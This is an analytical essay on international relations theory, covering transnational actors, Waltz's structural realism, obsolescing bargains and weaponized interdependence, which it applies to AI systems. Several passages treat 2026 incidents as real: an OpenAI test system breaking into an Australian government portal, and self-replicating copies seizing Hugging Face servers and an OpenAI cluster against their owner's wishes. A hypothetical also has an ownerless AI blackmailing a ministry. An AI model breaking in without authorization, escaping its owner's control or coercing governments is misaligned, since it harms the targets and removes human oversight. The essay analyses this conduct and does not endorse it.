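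The first two features contradict the billiard-ball model that Nye had criticized. When several channels connect societies, it is hard to treat states as coherent units that deal only with each other, and when issues have no fixed order, security does not automatically come first. The book presented complex interdependence as an ideal type rather than a description of the world, to be compared with an equally simplified realist one. Most real relationships would fall between the two. The book compared American relations with Canada and with Australia and found the Canadian case closer to complex interdependence, partly because Australia relied more on American military protection.

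*Power and Interdependence* also divided the 1971 work's loose idea of sensitivity into sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much, and how quickly, an outside change hurts a country before it has time to change its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt. Suppose two countries each import 35 percent of their oil and the price rises sharply. They are equally sensitive, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is much more vulnerable.

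Vulnerability matters more than sensitivity for understanding power. If a customer is sensitive but not vulnerable, a supplier can threaten it with only a few bad months, until it makes other arrangements. But vulnerability depends on policies nobody has tried yet, so a government can only estimate its own, and an outsider has to guess.

### Counting who acts

Case studies did not show how common transnational actors were. Researchers can measure this with event coding, which turns reports of events into entries of who did what to whom. They can then count how many entries have a state on both sides, on one side or on neither. *The web of world politics* (Mansbach, Ferguson and Lampert, 1976) applied this method to non-state actors. If states were the only significant actors, the entries with a non-state actor would be few or trivial.

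Such a count tests the state-centric model more fairly than a collection of chosen cases does, but it has limits. An entry records that an organization did something but doesn't show that this changed what a government did. Public sources also omit quiet influence and anything nobody has noticed. The Medicare breach, for example, would have been absent from any dataset until OpenAI reported it.

A coder who did enter it would have to name the actor. If the coding rules accept only people and organizations, the coder will enter "OpenAI", and AI systems will never appear in the data, however much they do. If the rules accept software, someone has to decide whether 700 copies of a model are one actor or 700. Either way, the count would partly depend on the coding rules.

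### The Medicare breach under the 1971 definition

In the Medicare breach, information moved from Services Australia, an Australian government agency, to OpenAI, an American company. This flow counts as communication, and because OpenAI is not part of a government, the breach was a transnational interaction. That classification does not depend on what the software was or whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the breach. The definition applies to the AI system through the status of its developer, and it will apply the same way to any AI system with an identifiable owner.

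The breach itself was probably not political. The system was looking for figures on medicine spending, and there is no sign that it was trying to change what the Australian government did. The matter became political in September, once the prime minister knew about it and raised it with the company. OpenAI passes the three tests for a significant actor fairly easily. It runs its business without instructions from Washington, it controls money, computers and the logs that Australia needed, and it has argued its case before a foreign parliament. The system fails at least the test of taking part in political relationships. The copies in the Hugging Face case came closer on resources, because they controlled one of OpenAI's clusters for a time, but they did not use it to pressure a government.

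Several of the effects that Nye and Keohane listed are still visible. Australia depended on OpenAI to learn that someone had broken into its own portal. The news was slow to reach the prime minister's office, which showed that the government's procedures were not built for it. Washington could try to use an American developer to influence other governments, as it used IBM, but nothing suggests that it did so in this case. The closest thing to a private foreign policy was OpenAI's statement to parliament that it would welcome a legal duty to report. OpenAI was taking a position on another country's legislation, a milder form of what the oil companies did.

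The distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability helps to separate two problems that participants in the Australian debate tended to treat as one. Services Australia could take the portal offline within hours of confirming the weakness, so it was sensitive to the weakness but not very vulnerable to it. Its dependence on developers for information is harder to end. A legal duty to report would give developers a stronger reason to share information, but the government would still rely on them to search their own records well.

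The planned regulator may widen the control gap at first. Until 2026 nobody expected the Australian government to know what American companies' test systems were doing on its websites. Once an agency has that job, every breach it misses counts as a failure, even if the government is no worse at finding breaches than before.

### When the owner is not in charge

OpenAI had not told its system to break into the portal. Under the 1971 definition, the system's position is the same whether or not it follows instructions. The definition therefore helps in deciding whom to call, but it is of little use for predicting what the system will do next. Someone who knew only OpenAI's interests would not have predicted a break-in that embarrassed the company in front of a foreign parliament.

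The classification in the conclusion to the special issue fits an AI system better. It treats the system as a loosely controlled part of a private organization, like the divisions of the oil company. But Keohane's reasons for transgovernmental relations don't carry over. He argued that officials defend their departments' interests and cultivate people they have met. An AI system has no budget to protect, and a copy that starts afresh with each task has no acquaintances in other governments. To explain its conduct, a researcher would have to look at how the developer trained it and what the task rewarded.

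If a ministry ran the system, both parties to the same break-in would be governmental. Classified by the parties' positions, the event would then be interstate, like espionage, even if no minister had known of it. "Transgovernmental" would be a closer description, since the cabinet neither controlled nor guided what happened. But the injured government could not easily tell an unauthorized break-in from an ordered one. It would have to take the other side's word that the software had acted against instructions, and a government that had ordered the break-in would give the same explanation. If the target were a private company, the event would still be transnational, whatever the ministry intended.

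Contracts make the categories even harder to apply. A ministry might give the instructions while a private developer owns the model and runs it on its own computers. The 1971 rule classifies a party by whether it is an agent of a government, and a contractor carrying out a ministry's task is one. If the system goes beyond the task, it is unclear whether the developer was still acting for the ministry. In this arrangement, a party's position is no longer easy to see, which was Nye and Keohane's reason for using it.

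A system that had replicated itself beyond any owner's control would be even harder to classify. Nye and Keohane wrote of nongovernmental actors as individuals or organizations, and an ownerless system is neither in any ordinary sense. It would fit the rule in that it would not be an agent of any government, but so does an influenza virus, and nobody calls an epidemic a transnational actor. Calling the system "nongovernmental" would mean only that no government owned it, and would not identify anyone to whom a state could complain.

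The test for a significant actor might be more useful in such a case than the test of position. A system that controlled money or computing power and threatened to publish a ministry's files unless the ministry met a demand would be using resources to change another actor's behaviour across a border. The 1971 definition was never meant to settle whether such a system acts "consciously". If the word is read to mean only "deliberately", one could look at whether the system adjusted its threats to the ministry's replies. On that reading, an ownerless system could qualify, and even a private foreign policy would no longer need an organization behind it. A reader who takes the word literally would have to treat the system as part of the environment of world politics, along with geography and technology.

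## The realist answer: major states define the structure

Nye and Keohane had shown that firms, banks and churches could affect dealings between governments. The structural realist Kenneth Waltz agreed, but he did not think this called for a new theory. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that states had never been the only actors in world politics. He argued that a theory needs to count only the major states, which is a narrower claim than the state-centric model makes.

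### Structure and process

Waltz separated a system's structure, which is how its units are arranged, from its processes, which are how the units deal with one another. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, Ruggie (1983), one of Waltz's most careful critics, lists the three parts of a political structure as Waltz defined it: the principle that orders the units, the functions that different units perform, and the distribution of capabilities among them.

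Waltz defined a political structure by its ordering principle, the functions of its units and the distribution of power among them. All three matter within a country, where someone is entitled to command, courts and parliaments do different jobs, and some offices have more power than others. Between countries, the ordering principle is anarchy, because no one is entitled to command. Waltz inferred that all states end up attempting much the same tasks, since each must look after itself, so he dropped functions from his description of international structure. That left anarchy, which has lasted for centuries, and the number of great powers, which changes occasionally.

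Waltz derived the balance of power from only two conditions, anarchy and units that wish to survive. When one state arms itself or finds an ally, others have to match it or fall behind, and their efforts tend to check its power, whether or not anyone intended that. He thought wars involving the whole system were least likely with two great powers, as there were when he wrote.

Waltz took his way of describing structure from economics. Economists classify a market by counting its large firms, as a monopoly, a duopoly or an oligopoly. A car market with three giant manufacturers and hundreds of small workshops is an oligopoly, and the workshops have to accept the prices the giants set. Waltz similarly classified international systems by counting their great powers, and he treated other actors much like the workshops.

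Waltz defined structure in terms of states because they set the terms for other actors. They often do so by leaving firms alone and letting informal rules develop, but they can step in when the rules no longer suit them. Washington's order to IBM-France would be an example. Waltz was also struck by how well weak states could obstruct large corporations. States also last longer than firms, and he would have bet that states, perhaps even Uganda, were more likely than Ford, IBM and Shell to be around in a hundred years.

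Waltz concluded that transnational movements were processes that might decide particular events but did not end anarchy or change the number of great powers. He thought much the same of international organizations, since states would fight to control any agency strong enough to manage the system. He later took a similar view of terrorists.

Waltz also wrote that scholars would need a theory that denied the central role of states only if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few of the minor ones. He saw no sign of that in 1979. This condition partly answers Willetts's complaint that state-centric writers put states first by definition, because Waltz specified what evidence would count against his theory. The test is demanding, though some realists would keep the theory even longer. An essay published by E-International Relations argues that realism needs no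 fundamental overhaul as long as states remain significant in conflicts between groups, even if they are no longer dominant.

The market analogy leaves unclear whether Waltz defined structure by the most powerful actors or by units of the same kind. A trade union can shut down a car industry, but no economist would count it as one of the firms, because it does not make cars. A powerful enough union, church or company would be part of the structure under the first definition, but not under the second, however powerful it became. His condition for abandoning the state-centric view fits the first definition, while his argument that states all perform the same tasks fits the second. The difference mattered little in practice in 1979, when the most powerful actors were all states.

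### Measuring dependence

Waltz had made part of the argument in "The Myth of National Interdependence" (1970), a chapter in a book on international corporations. The book's editor, the economist Charles Kindleberger, had written that the nation-state was "just about through as an economic unit". Waltz conceded in 1979 that if Kindleberger were right, scholars would have to redefine the structure of international politics, because a state's economic strength cannot be separated from its other strengths.

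Waltz argued against Kindleberger by comparing how much business countries do abroad with how much they do at home. A country that sells a twentieth of its output abroad can lose that trade and carry on. Ruggie infers that Waltz also considered how far countries specialize in different goods. Two countries that sell each other cars could each make do with their own, but a country that exports coffee and imports all its oil is in a weaker position.

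Waltz argued that interdependence falls as the number of great powers falls, because the remaining powers are larger and large countries do more of their business at home. Suppose six equal countries each sell 5 percent of their output to each of the other five, so that each sells 25 percent abroad. If they merge into two blocs of three, each bloc sells only 15 percent of its output abroad. The shipments are the same, but less of the trade crosses a political border, where another government could cut it off. Waltz concluded that the two-power world of his day was less interdependent than the world before 1914.

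Trade and investment figures supported Waltz's argument when he first made it. Ruggie (2018), in *The Balance of Global Public and Private Power*, a lecture in Waltz's honour, notes that trade and investment did not regain their late nineteenth-century share of national output until well into the 1960s and 1970s. Waltz repeated the argument decades later. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Globalization Fantasy*, he held that exports were about the same share of output as in 1910 and that virtually all multinational firms were "firmly anchored in their home bases".

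The National Interest's *Globalization and American Power* questions how global the economy had become, citing Linda Weiss's observation that 81 percent of the world's stock of foreign direct investment (businesses owned from abroad) was in high-wage northern countries in 1991. This is good evidence that much of the world was left out, but it also suggests that the rich countries, which included most of the major powers, were quite closely tied to one another.

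The economist Richard Cooper had reached the opposite conclusion from Waltz because he measured how quickly prices and investment responded to small changes abroad. Waltz accepted that they responded faster than before 1914 but thought this showed weak ties, since a buyer who switches suppliers over a small difference in price evidently doesn't need the original supplier. Waltz was using much the same distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability that Keohane and Nye made well known seven years later.

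Ruggie found a flaw in how Waltz applied his measure of interdependence. Waltz looked only at how dependent the great powers were, but he also used the number of great powers to explain the system's level of interdependence. Ruggie wanted a measure that covered other countries too, so that the supposed effect would not be defined by its cause.

### Firms under a great power's protection

Robert Gilpin also put states first, but he did so by explaining how multinational firms had become so important. Cohen recalls in *Robert Gilpin and the Early Development of International Political Economy* that Gilpin defined the field as the study of how the pursuits of wealth and power affect each other. Gilpin thought scholars of transnational relations had paid too little attention to power.

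In *The Politics of Transnational Economic Relations*, an essay in Nye and Keohane's special issue, Gilpin (1971) argued that the world economy rested on a political order. He was responding to a common view at the time, that economic and technical forces were creating a single world economy while people stayed loyal to their nation-states. In his account, transnational actors had prospered when it suited the dominant states to let them. British power had supported nineteenth-century foreign lending, and American power supported the multinational firms that spread after 1945.

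In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), Gilpin argued that American firms spread abroad because a dominant state had made it safe and profitable for them to do so, and because their expansion served that state's interests. The United States protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union, and the dollar was the main currency of international trade, so American companies could build factories in Europe without much fear of war or hostile governments. Washington even tolerated the European Economic Community's common tariff on American goods, partly because American companies could avoid it by producing inside the Community.

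Waltz's claim was about what a theory should count, while Gilpin made a claim about cause and effect that could be wrong even if Waltz was right. Gilpin's claim implies that multinational firms should decline if the dominant state becomes much weaker or turns against them. The decades after 1975 were a poor test of this, because the United States remained the strongest economic power for most of them and generally favoured foreign investment.

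Ruggie agreed in his lecture that American dominance mattered, but he emphasized that the dominant state was American. He doubted that a liberal order based on rules would ever have emerged if Nazi Germany had won the Second World War. This fits Gilpin's argument well enough, since Gilpin took into account what the dominant state wanted. It is harder to reconcile with Waltz's, because Waltz counted great powers without considering what kind of societies they were.

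Gilpin also worried that firms would weaken the state that protected them by moving capital and technology abroad. Ruggie's account of China's rise gives this some support, since it lists Western companies' investment among the things that helped, along with China's admission to the World Trade Organization on fairly favourable terms. If he is right, firms' decisions helped to change the distribution of capabilities, which is part of what Waltz called structure. Waltz could still reply that China enters the count of major powers as a state, but his theory starts from that count and does little to explain it.

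### The medieval problem

Ruggie had raised a larger version of this difficulty in his 1983 review. By Waltz's own account, medieval Europe was an anarchy like modern Europe, since neither the pope nor the emperor ruled over everyone else. Yet the two were very different, and a difference in the number of strong powers does not explain why.

In the Middle Ages several people could hold rights over the same land, and a ruler in one country could be a vassal in another. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer. A king of France might write on the same day to the count of Flanders, his vassal; the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Empire who drew a French pension; and the king of Sicily, who ruled a sovereign state but was also a prince of the French royal house. It would be hard to say which of these letters was foreign policy. Cities, commercial leagues and even universities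 could also count as legitimate political actors and might be allowed to send ambassadors.

Modern states have exclusive territories. Ruggie compared sovereignty to private property, because both give an owner the right to keep others out. The way political units are separated from one another had changed completely between the medieval and modern systems. Ruggie thought Waltz missed this change because Waltz left the functions of units out of his description of international structure. Waltz had asked only whether units did different jobs, and Ruggie thought he should also have asked what separates them.

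The review also asked what causes such changes. Waltz drew on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought societies were transformed partly by their "dynamic density", the amount, speed and variety of the dealings within them. Ruggie pointed to work by the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas on Europe between 1300 and 1700. Population growth made land scarcer, markets widened, and larger political units became better suited to trade and war. Rulers looking for revenue reorganized property rights and pushed aside their domestic rivals. In this case, dealings among the units changed the system's structure. Waltz classed such dealings as process, and his theory allowed structure to affect process but not the reverse. Ruggie wrote that the theory had "only a reproductive logic, but no transformational logic".

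Ruggie agreed with Waltz that the state system took priority as long as anarchy lasted, and he did not claim that the system was about to end. In earlier work, he had tentatively concluded that denser interactions around the world had so far led states to adapt their sovereign rights without changing the principle behind them.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz distinguishes changes of the system from changes within it. New kinds of transport, communication and weapons alter how states deal with one another, and he considers nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history. But states still had to provide for their own security, so the system remained the same. This is a good reply to the claim that a new technology must make the old politics obsolete, but it doesn't answer Ruggie's medieval example, in which the system changed profoundly yet remained an anarchy.

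### An order built on property and contract

In the 2018 lecture Ruggie argued that a second global order had developed alongside the system of states. It consists of multinational firms, their suppliers and the financial markets, and is based on property rights and contracts. Unlike an international organization, a supply chain needs no treaty, only ownership ties or contracts between companies.

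To show how large this order had become, Ruggie noted that about 80 percent of world trade was linked to the production networks of multinational firms. His iPhone had come from 785 suppliers in 31 countries. An estimated one job in seven worldwide was part of a global supply chain, and he thought the company at the top often affected those workers' rights more directly than their own government did. Private arbitrators settled disputes, and their decisions were enforceable against states. Yet almost no body of law covered a whole multinational, because each subsidiary is a separate legal person.

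Some of this counts against Waltz by his own standard, under which ties are weak if they are cheap to break. Ruggie noted that the Trump administration's attempts to disentangle supply chains were costly for American businesses and consumers, which suggests that even the largest economy had come to depend on those chains. Comparing exports with national output would not measure how hard it is to replace one missing part.

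Ruggie's case that firms now balance the power of states is less convincing. In one of his examples, Disney gave the Chinese government a stake in its Shanghai resort, and the government promised special protection against piracy of Disney's intellectual property. Each side had something the other wanted, but Disney could not have built the park without the government's permission. Ruggie also said that states' policy choices had made the private order possible, which is close to what Gilpin had argued. His better point is that no single state can easily undo the order now, because no central authority could regulate all of it.

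Ruggie was also a little unfair to Waltz. He said Waltz had seen non-state actors as "not at all productive" of outcomes in the system, but Ruggie's own review shows that Waltz had applied the phrase to rival theories, in which the system was merely the sum of what its units did. Still, the lecture identified how the spread of production networks had changed what governments could risk doing to one another. Waltz's framework did not explain this change, and the number of great powers gave no reason to expect it.

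### AI systems and Waltz's condition

To meet Waltz's condition, an AI system or its developer would have to rival a great power. Waltz ranked states by their population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He insisted that a great power must do well on all of these together, so excelling at one thing, such as breaking into computers, would not be enough.

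A developer has employees but no population, and its data centres stand on land that some state governs. Counting the running copies of a model as population, because they do work, would count the same resource twice, since the number of copies depends on how many computers are available. Economic capability is the developers' strongest point, but in Waltz's scheme most of it belongs to the state that governs them. OpenAI's income is part of the American economy, and the United States can tax the company and give it orders. A richer OpenAI therefore makes the United States look stronger on Waltz's list, unless the company becomes able to defy the government.

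The 2026 break-ins are the closest AI systems have come to military strength. The copies got into Hugging Face's servers, but they couldn't defend a border or hold territory. If a government used such systems as weapons, Waltz would presumably treat them as he treated nuclear weapons, as a change in how states provide for their security. They might help a country become a great power, which would alter the structure, but Waltz would still define that structure by counting countries.

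There was little political competence in either case. The copies were poorly coordinated, and OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own test. The copies temporarily controlled one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is the best evidence that a system can acquire resources against its owner's wishes, but OpenAI still halted the test.

Neither AI systems nor their developers come close to meeting the condition, so Waltz's theory loses nothing yet by leaving them out. But because it is a theory about great-power war and alliances, it explains very little about the Medicare breach. It gives no reason why an American company's software would break into an Australian statistics portal, or why the company would wait weeks to report it. Waltz's remark that weak states can obstruct large corporations is more useful. Australia, which is not a great power, got OpenAI to answer to its parliament,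 though nobody yet knows whether Australia can set the terms for foreign developers.

### Units that can be copied

If a future AI system rivaled a great power, it would meet Waltz's condition. But his theory might not be able to treat the system as just another great power, because the theory assumes that units perform similar tasks and want to survive.

Waltz assumed that states seek to survive because they must survive to achieve almost anything else they want. This reasoning does not depend on a fear of death, so software could also meet the assumption if a system resisted being switched off because it had not finished a task. But software can survive as a running copy, which may end when its task does, or as the model's weights, which can remain in storage after every copy has stopped. If the aim is to finish the task, another copy could do it just as well, so the loss of any one copy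 would matter little, whereas a state facing conquest has no copy to replace it.

Competition also works differently for AI models. In Waltz's theory, states imitate successful rivals because they may be overrun if they don't. With models, a developer decides which to keep, copy and retrain, and may choose those that score best on tests or sell best. Models can therefore become alike without any of them responding to a threat.

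Waltz illustrated the problem of trust under anarchy with a story about five hungry hunters. They agree to trap a stag together, but when a hare runs past, one of them grabs it and the others go hungry. If the hunters were copies of one model working for a shared score, none would have a reason to chase the hare. If each copy had its own score, it could again gain by abandoning the others. So being identical doesn't remove the need for self-help, and a researcher would have to know what the copies were rewarded for. The copies in the Hugging Face case sometimes cooperated and sometimes didn't.

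The number of units would be uncertain too. Waltz expected a world of two great powers to behave differently from a world of three, so counting copies of an AI system separately or together would affect what his theory predicts. The right count could change from week to week, depending on how closely the copies acted together, even if they controlled the same computers throughout.

The assumption about similar tasks causes the most trouble. States make laws, collect taxes, keep order and defend their territory. An AI system could become very powerful without doing any of this, and calling it a third great power would hide the most important difference between it and a state. Ruggie's description of the Middle Ages might be a better guide, because it allows for different kinds of powerful actors with overlapping authority. But even medieval leagues and universities were made up of people with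 recognized rights. A self-replicating system that no one owned would have neither sovereignty nor a place in Ruggie's private order, where firms hold property and sign contracts.

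## Bargaining between states and multinational firms

Waltz's theory did not explain why weak states could obstruct large corporations. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, had offered an explanation in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He argued that a foreign firm is strongest before it invests, because it can still go somewhere else. Once it has dug a mine, it cannot move it, and the government can demand a better deal. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Many people took the book's title to mean that firms had defeated states, and Vernon complained ten years later that readers remembered little besides the title.

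### How a bargain goes out of date

Suppose a mine costs $500 million to build and will earn $100 million a year after running costs for the foreseeable future. The firm could earn 15 percent a year on its money in other countries, so it will build only if it expects to keep at least $75 million a year. Before construction, the host government can therefore demand at most $25 million a year in taxes and royalties without driving the firm elsewhere.

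Once the mine is built, the firm cannot recover any of the $500 million by closing it, so its alternative to staying falls from 75 to nothing. The firm is now better off staying as long as it keeps anything at all, which lets the government take almost the whole 100.

These figures are limits, and the actual tax may be well below them. A government that has to compete with its neighbours for the mine may settle for 5 at the start. Later it may keep the tax low because only the firm's engineers can run the mine, or because it wants the firm to build a second one. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how such restraints weaken over time. Local companies learn the business and could replace the foreign one. The government also comes to think it is getting too little for what it gives, especially if the mine is more profitable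 than expected and the profits go abroad.

A firm that foresees this will want to recover its money early. If it expects to lose the mine after five years, it needs about $149 million a year to recover its $500 million with a 15 percent return, but the mine earns only $100 million a year. At that rate, recovering the investment with the same return would take almost ten years, even if the firm paid no tax. So a government that cannot make a believable promise may never get the mine, and would then have no use for its power to demand more from the firm later.

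### Copper in Chile

The best-known study of the model is Theodore Moran's *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974). Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, had owned Chile's largest copper mines for decades. Moran found that Chile's position improved as its officials learned to tax, supervise and eventually run the industry. But its position weakened in 1955, when it offered the companies lower taxes to encourage them to expand. They had not yet spent the money for the expansion, so they regained some of the bargaining power they had before the first mine.

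Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971 under President Salvador Allende. Eden and colleagues report, citing an earlier study by Moran, that Kennecott got nearly full compensation and Anaconda got none. Kennecott had prepared for nationalization by selling a majority of its mine to the Chilean state in the 1960s and financing the expansion largely with outside money, including a loan from an American public lender. It had also sold copper in advance to customers in Europe and Asia. A government that seized the mine without paying would have come into conflict with these financiers and customers, while Anaconda had no such allies in Chile.

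The contrast shows that a firm can protect an immovable investment by making sure that others would also lose if it were seized. But the contrast was smaller in the end than Moran's early study suggested, because the military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 agreed to pay Anaconda about $250 million.

### Counting expropriations

In a 1984 article, Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, counted about 560 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1979. The annual number peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to 17 by 1979. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992 and found fewer than 20 more.

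An "act" in these data is the forced sale of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains that Kobrin chose this unit because firms are not comparable across countries. For example, 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka are not equivalent to Anaconda. As a result, the total number of acts is a poor measure of how much property changed hands.

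The rise in the count fits Vernon's model, since governments were seizing mines and oilfields that foreigners had built years before. The fall is harder to interpret. Kobrin gave four reasons for it. By 1976 governments had already nationalized nearly all of the mining and petroleum they cared about most. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become good enough at regulation to control firms without owning them, and the oil shocks and rising debts had left their countries short of foreign capital. Only the shortage of capital means that firms had become stronger. A government that can tax away most of a mine's profits has no need to seize the mine, and the count doesn't include that kind of control.

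Kennedy's more basic objection was that bargaining power alone did not explain many expropriations. He counted 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985 (a total somewhat different from Kobrin's and Minor's). Of the more than 300 governments that had ruled the 79 countries he studied, 28 carried out 374 of these acts. These 28 governments took over foreign firms in every major part of the economy, including banking and manufacturing. If they had been responding only to bargaining power, one would expect them to take the mines and leave the factories whose technology they needed. Kennedy thought they were rejecting dependence on foreigners, usually after colonial rule and often after a coup or revolution. Leaders who had taken power by force also felt little duty to honour contracts signed by the people they had overthrown.

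Kennedy chose these governments because they had seized so much, so radical leaders are to be expected among them. His comparisons with other governments are more informative. Allende had much the same socialist aims as João Goulart in Brazil and Juan Perón in Argentina, but foreigners still owned Chile's most important industry, while Brazil and Argentina had either nationalized their most important industries or never let foreigners dominate them. So having a big foreign-owned mine mattered even in Kennedy's account, though he and Vernon disagree about why.

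Other researchers attributed expropriation to political instability. One study of 50 countries had found that internal war was among the best predictors of expropriation between 1968 and 1976. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor reran the analysis with the published data and found that internal war explained only 6.5 percent of the variation. He suspected errors in the preliminary figures the original author had used. Economic trouble, measured by instability in export earnings, was a better predictor.

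Kennedy and Minor also disagreed about whether expropriation would return. Kennedy feared it would if indebted countries let foreigners back into their most sensitive industries, while Minor thought it very unlikely on a wide scale. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) describes large expropriations under way in the mines and oilfields of Bolivia, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela, all of which had nationalized these industries before. Kennedy was right that expropriation could return, but debt does not seem to have triggered it. Oil and metal prices were high at the time, and Vernon's model would predict expropriation under those conditions. If a price rise lifts the mine's earnings from 100 to 180 and the tax stays at 25, the firm keeps 155, more than twice what it needed in order to build.

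Hajzler also mentions evidence that the countries most likely to expropriate are better at attracting foreign investment in natural resources than in other industries. This fits poorly with the idea that investors punish broken promises. One possible reason is that mining companies have to invest where the ore is.

### Why factories did better than mines

Manufacturers have more choice than mining companies about where to build. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Kobrin used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power helped explain the outcomes but that, unlike in mining, the bargain had no built-in tendency to obsolesce. He measured success by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company kept. That share is easy to observe, but a firm can own all of a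 subsidiary and still pay heavy taxes on it.

In Mexico's car industry, bargaining power moved the other way, from the government to the firms. Eden and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Bennett and Sharpe, who found that the government was strongest when the foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted to sell to Mexicans and needed its permission. Once Mexican suppliers and dealers depended on the carmakers, the government had more to lose from a fight. The carmakers also kept promising new technology and could withhold the next model, whereas a mining company provides most of what it can offer in the first few years.

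Oil companies in Canada in the 1980s could also move some of their assets. When the government introduced the National Energy Program, which they disliked, they cancelled new projects, moved drilling rigs out of the country and got Washington to take their side. They defeated the program even though they could not move the oilfields, according to the study that Eden and colleagues cite.

### Promises that a court can enforce

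Governments that wanted investment looked for ways to make their promises believable. The main one was the bilateral investment treaty, in which two states agree to protect each other's investors. Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959, and more than 2,000 are in force today. Most let a firm take the host government to international arbitration without having to persuade its home government to take up the case.

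In the mining example, a treaty might oblige the government to pay $500 million if it seizes the mine. If the government has to borrow that money at 15 percent, it pays $75 million a year in interest and is left with a gain of $25 million a year, the same amount it could have taken before construction. The treaty therefore keeps the bargain from becoming obsolete, provided that someone can make the government pay.

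Collecting an arbitration award can be slow. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and a tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, which it has had great trouble collecting. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela all withdrew from the World Bank's arbitration convention during those years, though Ecuador later rejoined. It is also doubtful whether investment treaties serve the countries that sign them. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in 1998 that each poor country gains by signing if its rivals do not, because investors will prefer it, but that once all have signed, none has an advantage and all have given up bargaining power.

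### Three-sided diplomacy and structural power

Vernon's model has one firm and one government. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), by John Stopford and Susan Strange, added negotiations between governments and between firms, which affect what a government and a firm can demand of each other. Stopford and Strange argued that states had begun to compete for shares of the world market more than for territory, and that they needed firms with technology and foreign customers to do so. A government that makes heavy demands on one such firm has to consider how that will affect others it hopes to attract.

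This fits how most governments came to behave. Eden and colleagues note that few of them now screen foreign investors at the border, and that cities compete to offer the best terms. They conclude that scholars should keep the idea of bargaining but drop the assumption that a bargain is struck at entry and then obsolesces. In their model, a firm bargains repeatedly over every policy that affects its industry, and its aims may overlap with the government's. This model covers many more cases than Vernon's but lacks his clear prediction about who will gain over time. *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2023) also points out that research in this tradition has paid more attention to differences between firms than to political differences between host countries.

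Susan Strange thought that bargaining was only the visible part of power. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished relational power, the power to get someone to do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, the power to set the conditions under which others must act, without giving them orders. She located structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. For example, when the American central bank raised interest rates around 1980, countries that had borrowed dollars had to pay far more on their debts, though nobody in Washington had ordered them to and their governments had no one to bargain with.

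Gilpin had said that a dominant state made the world safe for its firms, and Strange agreed that this kind of American power was still immense. But she came to think that much of this power was moving away from governments. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, quotes her later claim that on many crucial issues markets had become the masters of governments. Strange attributed this to new technology, privatization, the move of manufacturing abroad and corporate tax avoidance.

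Structural power is hard to distinguish from mere influence. The central bank was trying to stop inflation at home, and the damage to Latin America was a side effect. Nye and Keohane would not have called that politics, because nobody was trying to change the debtors' behaviour. Strange's concept includes unintended effects, so it covers cases that theirs excludes. But a scholar who uses it has to show who could have set the conditions differently, because otherwise anyone who affects anyone else would have structural power.

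### Firms' networks as chokepoints

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, identifies one kind of structural power that can be traced in detail. Global networks tend to have a few hubs that carry most of the traffic, because firms find it efficient to build them that way. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it order such monitoring or exclusion.

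Their leading case is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium through which banks send each other payment instructions. Banks founded it in 1973 for their own convenience, and it now connects more than 11,000 institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get data from SWIFT's computers in Virginia, which let it trace suspected terrorists' payments. The programme stayed secret until 2006.

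SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012. Members of the US Congress threatened to penalize the company if it went on serving Iranian banks, and in March the European Union ordered it to disconnect those under EU sanctions. Most of them regained access after Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers. In November 2018, after the United States had left the agreement, SWIFT again suspended several Iranian banks, although European governments opposed the American sanctions. SWIFT's head office is subject to Belgian and European law, but US pressure worked because its member banks need access to dollars.

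Like Vernon's firm, which could not move its mine out of the host country, SWIFT was weak because it could not leave a network that depends on the dollar. The United States took advantage of this even though SWIFT has its headquarters elsewhere. States can overuse this power, however. Russia and China have both built their own payment messaging systems, which are much smaller than SWIFT, but each new threat gives more banks a reason to join them.

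### Comparing firms with countries

SWIFT would rank nowhere near the top of a list of the world's largest companies. Such lists have been popular since at least 1971, when Nye and Keohane cited a finding that in 1965 some 85 firms each had annual sales larger than the gross national product of 57 voting members of the United Nations. Like Willetts's later comparison, this one overstates the firms' size, because sales include the value of what a firm buys from its suppliers, while national product counts only the value each firm adds. If a carmaker buys parts for 70 and sells the finished cars for 100, it adds 30. National product would count 100 in total, while the sales of the carmaker and its suppliers would add up to 170.

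In 2002 the economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman recalculated the list of the world's 100 largest economies, using value added to measure firms. They found that 37 were companies, and only two of those were in the top 50. People had been claiming that about half of the 100 were companies.

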